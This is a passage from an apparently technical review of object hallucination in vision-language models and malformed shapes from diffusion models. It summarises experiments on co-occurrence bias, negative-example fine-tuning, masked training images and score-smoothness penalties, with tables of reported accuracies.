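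*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) tested the table example more directly, using pictures that had a dining table but no person, cup or bottle. A standard model often named the missing objects. Removing the main components of a text-related bias from the model's representations made these errors much less frequent, which suggests that the bias helped cause them.

An object the model has already mentioned may lead it to add a false one, as an object in the picture can. An invented fork, for example, could lead to an invented knife. In two comparisons in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025), 20% and 16% of the hallucinated objects were the ones that appeared most often in the training data with something mentioned earlier in the description. But at least 80% in each case were not, so this simple form of co-occurrence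 explains only some of the errors.

### Training with questions whose answer is "no"

Early models may have answered "yes" so often because their fine-tuning data contained almost no "no" answers. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 examples that included questions about absent objects, wrong details of real objects and false background facts. GPT-4 wrote the examples from detailed captions, without seeing the pictures. Expert annotators checked a sample and judged 85% of GPT-4's answers acceptable.

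The researchers then varied the ratio of positive to negative examples and tested the model on yes-or-no questions.

| Positive to negative examples | Right when the answer was "yes" | Right when the answer was "no" |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | 100% | under 10% |
| 2:1 | 95% | 50–59% |
| 1:1 | 92% | 80–89% |
| 1:2 | 87% | 80–89% |
| All negative | 10% | at least 90% |

If a model ignored the picture and answered "yes" to a fixed share of questions, its two scores would add up to 100%. The totals were close to that after training on either one-sided set. After training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the scores added up to more than 170%, so the model was using the picture and hadn't just switched from "yes" to "no".

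Training on negative examples helped less with the objects a model has most reason to expect. On POPE, where guessing scores 50%, fine-tuning on LRV-Instruction raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy from 52% to 86% for random objects, from 57% to 73% for common objects, and from 60% to 65% for objects that often appear with those in the image. The starting scores are odd because they are higher for the harder questions, and the original POPE study found the reverse. Measured from that study's 51% for the last group, the gain is 14 points, still less than half the gain for random objects.

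The two datasets in this comparison also differed in more than their share of negative examples. The new one covered 16 kinds of task and was larger and more varied than the one it replaced, so variety may account for some of the improvement.

Narrow fine-tuning can make object hallucination worse. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on RefCOCO, a data set of phrases that each identify an object in a picture, lowered POPE accuracy below the original model's. One possible reason is that these phrases describe objects that are present. Adding a training signal based on the words the model links to each patch of the picture raised accuracy instead, with the same data set.

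### Removing an object from a familiar picture

Models can make these errors even on pictures they trained on, where they should do best if too little exposure were the cause. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with the one behind POPE, took 500 MSCOCO training photographs and covered one object in each with a black rectangle. When asked whether the object was in the picture, LLaVA-1.5 7B was right about 95% of the visible objects but only 49% of the covered ones.

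The same model scored higher on pictures from a part of MSCOCO that was not in its training data. Exposure to pictures in training therefore seems to have increased the errors, which counts against the under-training explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because this comparison covers only LLaVA-1.5. A black rectangle also doesn't clearly show that an object is absent, since a dog-sized one on a sofa might be hiding a dog.

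To weaken the associations, the researchers had each model describe pictures from its own training data, then collected the phrases in which it named absent objects. They trained the model to make those phrases less likely, using the loss

loss = − Σ log p(correct text) + α · Σ log p(hallucinated phrase)

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second, weighted by α, falls as the hallucinated phrases become less probable. The method changes only the model's last layer, the unembedding layer. Each cell below gives the result before and after this training. I calculated the after-training figures for visible objects from the study's other scores.

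| Model | Right about visible objects | Right about covered objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 95% → 82% | 49% → 84% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 88% → 92% | 94% → 92% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 96% → 92% | 78% → 90% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 95% → 85% | 64% → 90% |

LLaVA gained 35 points on covered objects and lost 13 on visible ones, so part of the improvement comes from answering "no" more often. The rest is a real gain, and it carried over to free descriptions, where the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell from 25.1% to 18.3%. The improvement required no new pictures. Size didn't help, since the largest Qwen2-VL model began with the worst score of the three on covered objects.

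Li and colleagues argue that LLaVA had the right information but failed to use it, much as language models fail to recall facts they encode. They trained simple classifiers to detect dogs from the model's internal states. On 177 pictures with the dog covered, the classifiers were right at least about 95% of the time, compared with 81% for the model's own answers. But the right answer was "no" for all 177, so a classifier biased towards "no" would also have done well.

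Other researchers make pictures that lack an expected object and use them for preference tuning. *HII-DPO* (2026) removes prominent objects from scenes to counter associations such as the one between kitchens and sinks. *Antidote* (2025) generates pictures of things like a car without wheels and asks the model about the wheels.

### Malformed shapes

Image generators also hallucinate. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, used a set of 22,000 small pictures, each divided into three vertical strips. Each strip is reserved for one kind of shape (triangle, square or pentagon) and can hold at most one. They counted a generated picture as a hallucination if it broke these rules, for example by repeating a shape or putting one in the wrong strip.

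They trained the same kind of model on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the data. Each smaller set was part of the next, so the sets differed only in how many pictures they contained.

| Share of the training pictures | Malformed, standard training | Malformed, with the researchers' method |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89.7% | 20.5% |
| 50% | 57.2% | 13.2% |
| 75% | 55.2% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 29.5% | 3.0% |

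Each increase in data helped, though by varying amounts. The training method mattered more, since the researchers' method produced fewer malformed pictures with a quarter of the data than standard training did with all of it.

These models, called diffusion models, start from random noise and turn it into a picture in many small steps. At each step the model estimates the score, which is the direction in which a change to the pixels would most increase the picture's probability:

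score(x) = ∇ log p(x)

The true score pushes an unfinished picture towards a valid one, and it changes direction abruptly halfway between two valid pictures. A trained model learns a smoothed version. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) shows a case in which the learned score is zero in this halfway region, so a half-formed shape gets stuck. In a simpler test on single numbers, Bhosale and colleagues found that less training data made the learned score smoother and produced more invalid results. Their method penalises smoothness during training.

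The 29.5% rate is specific to one kind of model. In the same study, 7.2% of the pictures that another standard diffusion model produced from the same shapes were malformed. In *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025), the rate on a version of this task was 6.0% before any correction.

### Why a malformed picture is not a false claim

A picture with two triangles breaks a rule that every training picture follows, so each new example helps the model learn the rule. No such rule determines Henrike Osterbaan's birthplace, so a model could not learn it from a thousand biographies of other hydrologists. The sentence "Osterbaan was born in Utrecht" is also well formed, even if it is false. A malformed picture is more like a garbled sentence, which large language models rarely write. An image generator can likewise draw an anatomically correct portrait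 of the wrong woman.

Another remedy is possible because a program can check the shapes without any facts about the world. Bhosale and colleagues trained a model on 90,000 pictures of playing cards, had it generate 15,000 more, added the valid ones to the training data and trained again from scratch. Over six rounds, the share of malformed cards fell from 8.0% to 1.1%. This wouldn't work for birthplaces unless the checking program already had the answers.

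### More pictures or different pictures

Whether more data reduces object hallucination depends on what the data contains. If 800 of 1,000 training pictures of dining tables include forks, adding 10,000 more in the same proportion leaves the share with forks at 80%. Adding 600 pictures of tables without forks lowers it to 50%, because 800 of the 1,600 pictures now include one. The larger addition could still train the model to recognise forks better, which would help it detect when one is missing, but it wouldn't weaken the learned association between tables and forks.

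Training on questions about absent objects also has a different effect from training on pictures that lack an object usually found in the scene. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists the two as separate remedies. A model trained to answer "no" when asked about an elephant at a dining table gets practice in saying "no", but it can answer correctly from the type of scene alone. If it is asked about a fork and the table has none, it has to check the picture for a fork to answer correctly.

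A few hundred suitable pictures may be enough to get much of the benefit. *See Different, Think Better* (2025) fine-tuned models on altered versions of pictures, in sets of 50 to 2,000. Results improved as the sets grew, then levelled off. Four sets of about 500 pictures gave scores within 0.7 points of one another, so the choice of pictures hardly mattered. But every set contained altered pictures, so the experiment can't show whether the same number of ordinary ones would have worked as well.

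A direct test would train one group of models on different numbers of table pictures while keeping the share of pictures with a missing fork fixed. It would train a second group on a fixed number of pictures while varying that share. None of these studies of image description did both.
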